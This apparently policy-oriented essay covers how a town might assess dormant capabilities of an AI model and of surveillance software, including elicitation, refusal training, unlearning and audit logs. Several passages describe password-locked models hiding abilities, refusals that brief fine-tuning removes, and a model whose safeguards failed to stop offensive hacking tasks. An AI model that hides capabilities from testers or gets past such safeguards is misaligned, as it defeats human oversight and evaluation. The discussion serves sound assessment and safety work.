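The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 13 points, but training on one worked solution raised it by about 35. The training may have added new ability as well as uncovering what was hidden. If so, a tester without the password, judging by the training result, would have overestimated how much Oak was hiding.

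Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one. They define a model's "accessible support" as everything it can practically produce with a limited number of attempts and limited computing. Training elicits an ability if it makes something in that set more frequent, and creates one if it adds something the model could not practically produce before.

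They use a standard formula for training that rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. For two possible answers *a* and *b*:

log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Here *p* is the probability of an answer before training, *q* is the probability afterwards, *R* is the reward for the answer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 99%. The first term on the right is then log(1/99), or about −4.6. If the reward term is 6, the total is 1.4, so the right answer is about four times as likely as the wrong one after training. Training has raised the right answer's frequency from 1% to 80%, although the model could already produce it.

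A jump of that size would look like a new ability to anyone who tested the model once before training and once after. Evaluators can check by giving the original model many attempts. If it sometimes succeeds, the training probably brought out an existing ability. If the original probability of success is zero, no reward can raise it under this formula, and the model needs something new, such as better examples, a tool or more information.

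Li and Liu place a harder case between these two. Some tasks need a long series of steps. The model might manage each step alone but rarely all of them in the right order. Repeated attempts may never produce the whole series, while software that saves good partial results might. The result of their test also depends on the number of attempts allowed, because an answer that never appears in 20 attempts may appear in 10,000. They offer the idea as a way to think about the problem and don't claim to have the one correct measurement.

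The distinction helps to decide which abilities an assessor should treat as dormant:

- The assistant identifies sick residents after a clerk rewords the request. The model had this **latent capability** all along.
- The assistant identifies them after the administrator connects it to a database of disability benefits. The connection supplied the missing information, so this is an **unlockable capability**.
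- A company collects 50,000 letters with the writers' medical histories and trains the model for months until it can identify illness. This is a **new ability**, and it was not dormant in the assistant that the town bought.

The third case resembles adding face recognition to an ordinary camera, which takes too much effort to count as a dormant capability. But if the training needs only one worked example and the town or the vendor can run it, the assessor should count the resulting ability as unlockable, even if the training created part of it.

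### Using one model to explore another

All of these methods need a tester who has thought of an ability to look for. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to find abilities that nobody had thought of. They used one model as a "scientist" to invent tasks for another:

1. The scientist sees a sample of the tasks it has already invented.
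2. It proposes a new type of task and writes the instructions and the scoring method.
3. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to an earlier one.
4. The other model attempts the task several times, and the system records whether it usually succeeds or fails.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o played both parts for 5,000 rounds. It produced 1,330 types of task that passed the test for novelty, at about ten cents each. They ranged from word puzzles to interpreting legal texts. Surprisingly, the model solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to do three simple sums in a row.

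Human reviewers found 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though less on very difficult tasks, and the scoring was slightly too lenient. That is a problem for anyone looking for unexpected abilities, because success would be most surprising on the hardest tasks.

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, so the list would have kept growing. This is some direct evidence that the list of a general model's abilities has no practical limit. The count also depends on how finely the system divides tasks, since two puzzles that need the same skill may both pass as new.

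The list also depended on which model generated the questions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still answering, the system found 2,873 new types of task, including many more that combined distant subjects than before. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists. Comparing the models' lists by capture-recapture would probably underestimate how many abilities are missing, because models trained on much of the same text may overlook the same ones.

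The experiments used 2024 models and tasks that needed only one written answer. They don't show how well the approach would find abilities that depend on tools or many steps. Later work has adapted the technique. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), for example, instructs the scientist to create tasks that separate models with different levels of expertise.

A deployer could use a simple version with only an ordinary account. The town's assessor could ask another model for 200 things somebody might try to learn from residents' letters, remove the duplicates, and test the assessed model on the rest using invented letters. A few suggestions might involve abilities the assessor had never considered, such as recognizing that two anonymous complaints have the same author.

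### What published tests leave out

Instead of running tests, the town could look for published research on whether AI can infer illness from writing. It would have to find out which model the researchers tested and how hard they tried to draw out the ability. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often academic papers report these details. They identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields, and obtained the full text of about a quarter of them.

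Only 36 of the 3,052 full texts that could be checked on this point (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to the model. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on, and among papers on models that could use tools, fewer than 6% reported whether the model had any. Only 18% gave the date of the test, which matters because a provider may change a model without changing its name.

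The models were often out of date as well. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each one with the best model available at the time of the test. The median gap was about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the papers that did, the gap was about a third as large. They estimate that about half of the papers' abstracts still drew conclusions about AI in general.

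The audit relied mainly on an AI model to read the papers, and people checked a sample. It recorded what researchers reported without repeating their tests, so it doesn't show that their results were wrong. But its findings do mean that a paper reporting that "AI cannot infer illness from letters" would be poor evidence about the town's assistant. A paper reporting success would be more useful, because if a weak model succeeds with little elicitation, a stronger one probably can too.

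### What testers can certify

A tester can certify that a model has an ability by showing it succeed on new questions under stated conditions, but no one can certify in the same way that a general model lacks one. At most, a tester can report that a serious search found nothing, for example "no successes in 100 attempts with this version, these tools and this budget".

If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task that it couldn't pass by luck, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. But at that rate, a town that used the model to process 10,000 letters a year could still see up to about 300 successes. The 3% limit applies only to the conditions of the test, and a new prompt or tool could change the success rate.

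Further training can't set a firm upper limit on what a model can do either. It brought out more than the password did in Oak's case, but fell far short on the models with a stronger lock. A tester who has trained a model on good examples and still found nothing has much better evidence than one who has only reworded a few requests, but could still have missed an ability.

### What a deployer can ask for

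It would be unreasonable for the town to demand a complete list of the model's abilities, or a promise that it has no others, since no provider could honestly supply either. The tests in the Code of Practice leave out most of what the town wants to know, so it could ask the vendor, and through the vendor the model's provider, for:

- the exact version of the model, the dates of the tests, and notice before the version changes
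- the settings behind each test result, including the reasoning mode, tools, surrounding software, number of attempts and computing budget
- results at several budgets, so that the town can see whether the scores were still rising when the test stopped
- a statement of whether testers tried further training, and what it brought out
- any results on a few abilities that matter to the town, such as inferring health or identifying the author of an anonymous letter

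A competent tester would already have written most of this down. The last request might require new work, which a vendor with thousands of small customers may refuse to do for just one. The town could then run its own short test with invented letters, using several wordings, repeated attempts and whatever tools the clerks have.

If the assistant succeeds, the town has its answer after an afternoon's work. If it fails, the assessor should write down what they tried rather than "the assistant cannot do this". "We did not find this ability in version 4, without web search, in 100 attempts" is less reassuring, but the next assessor can use it to see which conditions have changed and which test to repeat.

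## Whether a switched-off capability stays off

Once the town has found a capability, it could try to save work by locking it. If nobody can use the assistant's web search, nobody needs to assess what clerks might search for. This makes sense if the lock is strong, but some locks can be turned off with a single click. Before leaving a locked capability out of the assessment, the assessor needs to know who can unlock it and whether anyone would notice.

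### Barriers from weakest to strongest

The table ranks seven barriers by how well they would stop the town's own staff, starting with the weakest.

| Barrier | Who can get past it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Anyone on the staff | Ignoring the policy, or never having read it |
| Contract term | The vendor, or staff whose use it restricts | Breaking the contract and hoping nobody finds out |
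| User setting | Any user | A click |
| Administrator's lock | The administrator, or anyone with that password | A few clicks |
| Lock that only the vendor can open | The vendor, including a future owner | A request, a payment or a mistake |
| Version built without the function | Whoever installs a different version | An update or a new licence |
| Absent hardware | Whoever can buy and fit the part | Money and physical access |

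The order would change if the town were more worried about the vendor than about its clerks. A lock that only the vendor can open does not protect the town from the vendor, whereas a contract at least lets the town claim damages. Such a lock can also prevent the deployer from turning a capability off, as happened when San Diego wanted its streetlight cameras to stop storing video and the company refused.

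How well missing hardware keeps a capability switched off depends on how hard the hardware is to add. Some French police computers could not run BriefCam's face recognition because they lacked a graphics card, which a technician could fit in minutes. Adding microphones to thousands of streetlights would require a budget and a fleet of trucks, and people would probably notice.

The assessor can reasonably leave out a capability behind one of the last two barriers if somebody has checked that the function or part is missing, somebody will check again after each update, and staff can't easily move the data to another product that has the function. The New York police's drones fail the last condition, because officers can run a still from drone video through separate face recognition software. A capability behind any of the other barriers should at least get a short entry that names the barrier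 and the person who can remove it.

### The CNIL's remedies for BriefCam

France's data protection authority had to decide how strong a barrier to require after it found face recognition within reach of police investigators. In its formal notice to the interior ministry, the CNIL suggested these measures:

- disable the function from an administrator account, so that ordinary users cannot run it
- send an automatic alert to the organisation responsible for the data if someone reactivates it
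- ideally, use a version of the software that does not contain it

These were only examples. The order itself required the ministry to take "adequate" measures within two months and to prove that it had. The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo* (2024), a summary for the public, describes the choice as one between removing the function and restricting it.

Disabling the function from an administrator account would probably have prevented the illegal search during the 2023 riots, because the investigators would have had to ask someone to turn it back on. But Duthe and colleagues describe the administrator as a manager or user of the software, chosen by the unit's superiors. In a small unit, the administrator could be the investigator who wants the search. The administrator would also have needed to know the function existed.

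An alert would not have stopped the search, but the ministry could have learned of it within days instead of after a news investigation. However, an alert triggered only by reactivation is useless if nobody has switched the function off. In June 2025 the ministry told parliament that BriefCam runs on dedicated computers with no internet connection. That is good for security, but to get alerts from them, someone would have to connect the computers to an internal network or collect the alerts by hand.

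A version without face recognition would have made the search impossible in BriefCam, but the vendor did not announce one until 12 December 2023, several months after the riots. Before then, the police could have avoided the function by keeping a version from before it was added, but they would have gone without later improvements such as the number-plate search added in 2020. With either version, investigators could have run a still image through the face recognition tool in the police records database, which French law allows under separate rules and which an assessment of BriefCam alone would not cover.

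### What the ministry has done since

From 1 January 2024, Canon, which owns BriefCam, withdrew face recognition from the software it sells in France, according to Duthe and colleagues. The withdrawal did not remove the function from copies the police already had. In November 2024 the CNIL noted that functions resembling biometric processing were still available in the ministry's software and that staff could, at least in theory, use them.

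The ministry gave its fullest public account in June 2025, in reply to a parliamentary question from the opposition deputy Aurélien Saintoul (Saintoul, *Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*). It said the gendarmerie had uninstalled BriefCam and not reinstalled it. A small number of police units still used the software, and only individually authorised officers had access. The manufacturer had committed to blocking the face recognition module in the French version. The ministry was also developing a replacement, Système V, without face or number-plate recognition.

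The gendarmerie's choice is the easiest to judge, because a program can't search for faces on a computer where it isn't installed. The status of the remaining police copies is less clear. A "blocked" module may still be in the software, where the vendor could unlock it. BriefCam's announcement, which the CNIL quotes, described a stronger measure, a version that excluded face recognition from both the screens and the algorithms. The ministry did not explain which of these the police now have or mention an automatic alert. It cited the police director general's written instruction of February 2023, which is the weakest kind of barrier.

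The CNIL planned to close the case by letter if the ministry complied. There appears to be no public notice that the case has been closed, so outsiders have only the ministry's word that it complied.

### Refusals, filtering and unlearning

A general AI model has no switch for a single ability, because the same weights handle every request. A provider that wants to suppress an ability can try several ways of changing the model itself.

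In *refusal training*, the provider shows the model many examples of requests it should decline and rewards it for declining. The model may keep the knowledge but learn not to use it when a request looks like the examples. In *data filtering*, the provider removes documents or exercises from the training material before the model can learn from them. In *unlearning*, the provider trains a model further to make it lose knowledge it already has, for example by rewarding wrong or empty answers about one subject and normal answers about everything else.

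Refusals are usually the easiest to undo. Brief further training on examples of compliance can remove many of them, and training for a harmless purpose, such as teaching the town's assistant to write in the council's style, can weaken them by accident. Refusals sometimes fail without further training. When British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

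Unlearning changes a model more deeply, but it often hides knowledge more than it erases it. Researchers have repeatedly recovered much of the seemingly lost knowledge by briefly training the model on related material. Some other locks are harder to undo, such as the strongest password lock in the experiments by Le and colleagues, and a better unlearning method may be just as durable.

Filtering training data tends to last longest because it leaves less in the model to recover. Somebody who wants the ability back has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable material and more computing. In Li and Liu's terms, they would have to create the ability, not merely elicit it. But a filtered model can still use the missing facts if a user pastes them into a request or a web search finds them. Filtering also works less well for a skill that overlaps with useful ones than for a narrow body of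 facts.

The town's concern about illness is an example of this overlap. To stop the assistant from guessing that a resident is ill, the provider would have to remove much of what the model has learned about symptoms, medicines and everyday language, which would make it worse at answering a letter about disability benefits. The provider could train it to refuse direct questions about a resident's health, but a manager might learn much the same thing by asking which residents are likely to need home visits.

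### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published an unusually direct measurement of filtering in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, it also tested a version trained without the removal. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, these were the results:

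| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on these tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal erased only about a sixth of that gain. The released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as its predecessor, but an assessor who read only that Moonshot had removed hacking material might assume that the ability was gone.

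*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the skill came partly from security content mixed into general training data and partly from security tasks in the later training stage that rewards the model for solving problems. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Keeping those tasks may be why so much of the ability survived, because a model that is very good at finding mistakes in code can probably use much of the same skill to attack it. K3.1 Pro also builds on Kimi K3, so removing material from the new training could not remove what the older model had already learned.

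Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", rather than to remove the ability completely, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It reported that the model remained behind the best closed ones. It also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, especially in older systems that get little attention. An 81% score can count as a success by Moonshot's standard, but it is a poor reason for a deployer to leave hacking out of an assessment.

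Maier does not mention any test of whether further training would restore the lost points. This matters less than it would if the score had fallen to 5%, because an attacker would gain little by restoring those last few points and could instead download the DeepSeek model, which scored higher.

### When anyone can download the weights

A provider that keeps its model on its own computers can add safeguards outside the model. It can screen requests and answers with separate software, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and fix a weakness for every customer at once. When the British and American testers compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they used versions of the closed models with such safeguards turned off. The public versions have them on, as TechInformed notes, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to use the abilities the testers measured.

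Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without these outside locks. They can also train away its refusals, trying as often as they like without the provider knowing. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. Constantin points out that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. If Moonshot found a better way to remove hacking skills next year, the old copies would not change.

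In a model with open weights, a capability is strongly blocked only if the model never learned it or lost it in a way that survives further training. If the people of concern have the weights and the skill to retrain them, an assessor should treat a refusal as roughly equivalent to a setting the user can change.

The town's clerks probably have neither. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, and even running it takes expensive equipment, let alone retraining it. If the town used an open model, its main risk would still be a clerk or manager with an ordinary account, and a lock in the surrounding software might be enough to stop them. The town might also gain some control, because a vendor's update would not change a copy on the town's own computers, and a tester could use the methods that need access to the weights. But the town's administrator would then control every lock, and no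 provider would be watching for misuse. If the town rented the open model from a hosting company, that company could change it much as any other vendor could.

### Records that show whether a function stayed off

An assessor can see from the current settings that a function is off, but needs records to find out whether it was off earlier. A technical audit of BriefCam in Normandy shows that the two answers can differ.

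In November 2023 a court ordered Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of municipalities, to delete the data it had collected with BriefCam. The group then hired CNPP, a French organisation that does security audits, to look for evidence of whether it had used face recognition. According to CNPP's *Rapport d’expertise technique*, the auditor spent two days on the servers in December and checked several places:

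1. The face recognition menu was missing from the users' screen.
2. The three background services that run the function had stopped.
3. The three settings that control it differed from the vendor's defaults, which would have turned it on.
4. The database held no active list of faces to search for, and the folder for such photographs was empty.
5. The activity log contained one entry for a list of faces, which the IT department's account had created on 28 February 2023 and deleted eight seconds later.

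CNPP concluded that the group had not actively used face recognition. That seems right, since eight seconds looks more like a test or a mistake than an investigation. But the menu for creating such lists appears only when the function is on, so it was presumably on that day. The first four checks alone would not have revealed this.

The audit also casts some doubt on the national inspectors' account. Duthe and colleagues reported, on the vendor's word, that BriefCam's log does not record which functions a user runs. CNPP's log did not record every function, but it did record the creation of a list of faces, which a face search requires. Unless the police had older versions that recorded less, the inspectors could have searched the logs for such entries. The logs go back 365 days and the inspectors were working in the winter after the riots, so they might have been able to check whether the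 one search they knew of was the only one that year.

When CNIL staff visited the gendarmerie's intelligence unit in May 2024, they had nothing to examine because the unit had uninstalled its equipment two months earlier. In Normandy, somebody had shut the servers down abruptly before the audit, and BriefCam no longer worked properly when CNPP restarted it. A deployer that decides to remove a function should copy the logs and settings first.

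A useful log records each use of each function, with the time, the account and a case number or other reason. It should also record every change of setting and who made it, which Flock's system did not do when Mountain View's search settings came on. The deployer should keep each entry for longer than the gap between audits. If the town audits its assistant every two years but deletes entries after 365 days, half the entries will be deleted before anyone reviews them.

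The people who use a function should not be able to edit its log. Users couldn't change entries through BriefCam's administration screen, but CNPP found that two database accounts could write to them, and that the server's event logs contained the passwords for those accounts. There is no sign that anyone altered anything. A deployer can reduce the risk by sending a copy of each entry to a computer that the system's administrator doesn't control.

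Logs also pose a privacy risk, since a list of everyone the police searched for would itself be sensitive. An auditor checking whether officers used face recognition needs the function used, the account and the case number, but not the photograph.

An audit should compare the current settings with the approved ones, search the log for functions that are supposed to be off, and then try to use one of them. For example, the auditor could log in as a clerk and ask the town's assistant to search the web for a made-up name. If the assistant returns results, the lock has failed, even if the settings screen shows web search as off.

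Logging by function works less well for the assistant than for a surveillance product. The town can record each web search or database query because the assistant has to call a separate tool. But a clerk types a request for a draft into the same box as a request for a list of residents who complain, and a simple log would record both as messages. To tell them apart, somebody would have to read a sample of the requests, including the text of residents' letters. The town could have its data protection officer read only a few dozen randomly chosen requests a month, but a sample that small could easily miss a rare misuse.

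## Deciding which dormant capabilities are worth assessing

The town can't put a strong lock on every capability it finds or afford a full study of each one. In practice, the three views on scope differ most on cost. To choose between them, the town needs a rough idea of what an assessment costs and how much harm it prevents.

### What an assessment costs

Good figures on the cost of assessments are scarce. IAPP's *TRUSTe Unveils PIA Benchmarking Results* describes a survey by TRUSTe, a privacy company, in which 65% of respondents said that an average privacy assessment took at least 100 employee hours. Nearly half of the respondents worked in technology or finance, so a town might need less time. At an assumed €100 an hour, 100 hours would cost €10,000.

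Staff time may be harder to find than money. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 29 people who had worked on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). When asked for their three biggest challenges, 59% named lack of time and only 14% lack of budget. The most common answer, from 79%, was the complexity of the data processing, which extra functions would increase.

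Estimates for the EU AI Act are much higher, but they mostly concern providers. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute, estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Only providers of high-risk systems need one, and those that already have one would pay less. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the Act's total cost to European businesses at €31 billion over five years. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), that total included quality management systems, which European Commission staff left out because most of the companies already had them. The total also depended on how many systems would count as high-risk, which nobody knew.

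DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports on a study that put the cost of compliance at 17% of investment. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives a range of 0.07% to 1.34% for general-purpose models, which is low partly because these models cost so much to build. All these estimates predate the final Act, and none covers the cost of a town's own assessment.

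### Whether longer assessments are better

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020) collected 17 finished data protection impact assessments from EU institutions. They ranged from five to 55 pages and averaged about 16. The EDPS called length a weak indicator of quality, though it thought five pages too few. Lexgo's *Data protection impact assessments* (2020), a legal commentary, replies that a careful four-page assessment is not necessarily worse than a hasty 20-page one.

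An assessment's omissions probably matter more than its length. Several institutions assessed security cameras on buildings along possible routes of political demonstrations, but almost none mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from demonstrating. One paragraph on that risk would have been more useful than ten pages on server security.

The EDPS repeated the exercise with a larger sample. García Sánchez (2024), in *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*, reports preliminary results for 79 DPIAs:

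- 37 did not properly assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms.
- 15 lacked the legal minimum on necessity and proportionality, usually because they skipped proportionality.
- Only three recorded that the institution had consulted representatives of the people affected.

Many institutions gave risks numerical scores without explaining how they had reached those scores. The best DPIAs came from checklists with full written instructions and examples, especially where the author had to give a reason for each ticked box. The survey covered administrative data, and the EDPS excluded police work by bodies such as Europol, so the findings may not apply to surveillance systems.

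People who write DPIAs rate them more highly. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 58% called their results good or very good and only one respondent called them poor. But in noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026), 82% of privacy professionals working for organisations that control data said that risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. noyb, a campaign group, recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social media, so critics of current practice may have been more likely to answer. An assessor who knows that a project will be approved can still add useful safeguards, but is unlikely to stop a bad one.

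These studies give no reason to think that adding every dormant capability to a DPIA would improve it. If an assessor already neglects the rights of people affected by the approved use, their assessment of eight more functions will probably be weak too. Asking for written reasons on a few important questions looks like a better use of the time.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a score to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. Departments must also publish the results and update them when the system's functionality or scope changes, which is close to the third view.

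The assessment is a questionnaire. A 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The score puts each system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring more duties. A department needs a peer review for any system at level 2 or above, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

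Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later found that the government's rules were unclear about when departments had to release an assessment and did not require them to publish anything about peer reviews.

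Publishing the assessments has helped at least one outsider, an immigration lawyer who, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reads them to understand how software affects decisions about his clients. It is unclear whether the assessments have prevented much harm or what they cost departments.

### Assessing now or waiting

A simple model with invented numbers can show when a dormant capability is worth assessing before anyone switches it on. Suppose the capability is the link between the town's assistant and tax database.

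- *p* is the chance that somebody switches the capability on.
- *r* is the chance that the town then fails to do a new assessment in time.
- *q* is the chance that an assessment prevents the harm.
- *H* is the harm if nothing prevents it, in euros.
- *C* is the cost of the assessment.

If the town assesses the link now, it pays *C* for certain. If it waits, it pays *C* only if somebody makes the link and the town notices in time, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*). Assessing now therefore costs an extra *C* × (1 − *p*(1 − *r*)) on average.

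The benefit of assessing now comes from the cases that a later assessment would miss. Somebody makes the link, the change escapes a timely assessment, and an assessment would have prevented the harm. Assuming that an assessment made in time at switch-on works just as well as one made today, the town should assess now if:

*p* × *r* × *q* × *H* > *C* × (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))

In the table, *H* is €2 million and *C* is €10,000 throughout.

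| *p* | *r* | *q* | Benefit of assessing now | Extra cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | €30,000 | €9,500 | Assess now |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | €3,000 | €9,950 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | €6,000 | €9,100 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | €5,000 | €9,500 | Wait |

With the values of *r* and *q* in the first two rows, the choice changes when *p* is about 3.3%. In the third row, the town is much better at noticing changes, so it can wait. In the fourth, the assessment is too weak to be worth buying early. A later one would be just as weak, so this town should improve its assessments before deciding when to do them.

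The survey by Hansen and colleagues gives a very rough idea of *r*. Only 59% of respondents said they review a DPIA after a change to the process, and 52% after a change to the information system, so a value of 0.5 is not absurd. But these are shares of respondents, not of changes, and some respondents who don't review a DPIA after a change may still catch the change in a yearly review.

Under the model, a short look can also be worthwhile when a full study is not. Suppose an hour's work costs €100 and has a 5% chance of preventing the harm, perhaps because the assessor tells the administrator never to make the link without asking. Even at *p* = 0.01, the hour prevents an expected €500 of harm in the cases that would escape a later assessment (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05 × €2 million).

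### Where the model misleads

The town doesn't know *p*, and the known cases of function creep don't give a rate. Two honest assessors might guess 1% and 10% and get opposite answers from the model. A manager who wants to avoid the work could choose 2% and present the result as a calculation. The town would do better to work out the break-even value and then ask whether the real chance is clearly above or below it.

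The benefit also depends heavily on the assumption that early and late assessments work equally well. If an early assessor's chance of preventing the harm fell to 0.2 because they didn't know the plan, while a later assessor's stayed at 0.3, the benefit in the first row would fall from €30,000 to €10,000, barely more than the cost. If instead pressure to approve a finished link lowered only the later assessor's chance to 0.2, the benefit would rise to €40,000. Which effect is stronger probably varies from case to case.

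Some harms can't sensibly be priced. If residents stop writing to the council about their illnesses because they fear what the assistant will do with the letters, the harm doesn't appear as an expense in the town's accounts. The assessor could invent a figure, but the result would depend mostly on that figure. A total in euros also doesn't show who is harmed and how badly. A harm of €2 million could mean that 20,000 residents each lose €100, or that ten families each lose €200,000.

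The town pays for the assessment, but residents would suffer most of the harm. Suppose only €100,000 of the €2 million would fall on the town, in compensation and staff time. If the town counted only its own losses, the benefit in the first row would be €1,500 and it would wait. This is a good reason for the law or the council, rather than the department that pays for the study, to decide which harms the assessor must count.

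### A graded rule

The town can use the same reasoning without pretending to know the probabilities. The assessor lists every capability they have found and asks two questions about each:

1. Could somebody start using it without a decision that the assessor would hear about? The answer depends on how easy it is to activate and who holds the switch.
2. Could it cause serious harm that the town could not undo?

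An answer of "we don't know" counts as a yes. If both answers are yes, the capability gets a full study before the town signs the contract. If only one is yes, it gets a short entry, perhaps half a page, listing who can switch it on, the worst likely harm and the change that would require a full study. If both are no, one line in the list is enough.

Here is how six of the assistant's capabilities might come out:

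| Capability | Could start unnoticed? | Serious and permanent harm? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the tax database | Yes, the administrator can connect it | Yes, nobody can make a clerk forget a neighbour's debts | Full study |
| Guessing illness from letters | Yes, any clerk can ask | Yes, for the same reason | Full study |
| Sending messages without approval | Yes, through a vendor update | Yes, if private details reach the wrong person | Full study |
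| Reading scanned letters | Yes, any clerk can do it | No, a clerk can check the scan | Short entry |
| Searching the web | Yes, the administrator can turn it on | Probably not | Short entry |
| Analysing spreadsheets | No, the council must approve a dearer licence | No, staff can repeat the calculation | One line |

Translation is harder to classify, because a mistake in a letter about bin collection is easy to correct, but one in an asylum seeker's statement may not be. The assessor could write a short entry for routine letters and do a full study for statements that affect somebody's legal rights.

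Three full studies at €10,000 each would be expensive for a small town, but the town can reduce the number by changing who can switch capabilities on. If the contract requires the vendor to deliver new functions switched off and announce them first, automatic messages need only a short entry until the vendor announces them. If the official in charge of tax records must approve every connection and inform the assessor, the tax link also needs only a short entry. The assessor then has one full study left, on guessing illness, and can begin it with an afternoon of tests on invented letters.

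Only a lock that already exists and has been tested should lower a capability's rank. Canada is stricter. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains that the safeguards required at an impact level do not lower that level, so a department can't use them to move its system to a lighter category. The town could do the same for the second question and judge the severity of the harm as if every lock had failed.

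### What ISO/IEC 42005 and the NIST framework ask for

The closest international guidance is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). The standard is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and it has separate headings for a system's capabilities, its intended and unintended uses, and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

In its final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC suggests that an organisation might begin with a brief assessment to find out whether a system is high-risk and needs a full one. The graded rule applies the same idea to each capability within a system rather than to the system as a whole. This takes longer, but it makes it less likely that a letter-drafting assistant, for example, would pass as low-risk before anyone considered its link to the tax database.

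The draft also defines an unintended use as one the system is not designed for. A function that the vendor designed but the town has decided not to use does not fit that definition, so the assessor would have to record it under capabilities. ISO/IEC advises organisations to consider a reassessment when the intended use, users, data or surroundings change, and to complete it before making the change. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that organisations should set criteria for sensitive and restricted uses and decide who must approve them.

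The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation documents a system's intended purposes and estimates the likelihood and size of its impacts, based on its expected use and past uses of similar systems. Under Manage, the organisation ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources.

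An organisation that follows the NIST framework would therefore weigh much the same factors as those in the model. It could also find dormant capabilities by looking at past uses of similar systems. For example, a town buying streetlights with cameras would come across San Diego's case. But the framework has no separate step for functions the buyer has decided not to use, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A deployer could add the graded rule to either document without contradicting it.

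### Too much paperwork or too much discretion

Many people who write assessments would object to writing more. Respondents to noyb's survey saw DPIAs as a lot of work for limited protection. The internet industry association eco welcomed the EDPB's DPIA form but asked the board to limit reporting to what falls within the scope of a DPIA. Even a one-line entry for each dormant capability takes time, because someone has to find the capability first.

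The objection is strongest for small deployers with many ordinary products. A town with 60 software packages could spend more time listing their functions than checking the two or three that could hurt somebody. A sensible rule would cover only products that handle sensitive data, watch people or affect decisions about them. The entries can also be short. EDPB (2026) recommends concise language and describes its form as a record of the minimum an organisation should document.

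Attaching the vendor's papers would lengthen the assessment without improving it much. García Sánchez warns institutions not to simply copy their service providers' documents when choosing safeguards. Wang and colleagues add that general AI models' scores on tests of general capabilities are often only weakly related to their performance on real tasks. The council would learn little from ten pages of such scores about what clerks could do with residents' letters.

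Someone worried about abuse would object that the rule leaves too much to the assessor, who must judge what counts as "serious" and "unnoticed". A police department that wants face recognition later could give it a short entry today. The EDPS found unexplained risk scores even in institutions legally required to be objective. If the 82% of professionals who say that assessments reach a predefined outcome are right, many assessments would probably reach a predefined grade too.

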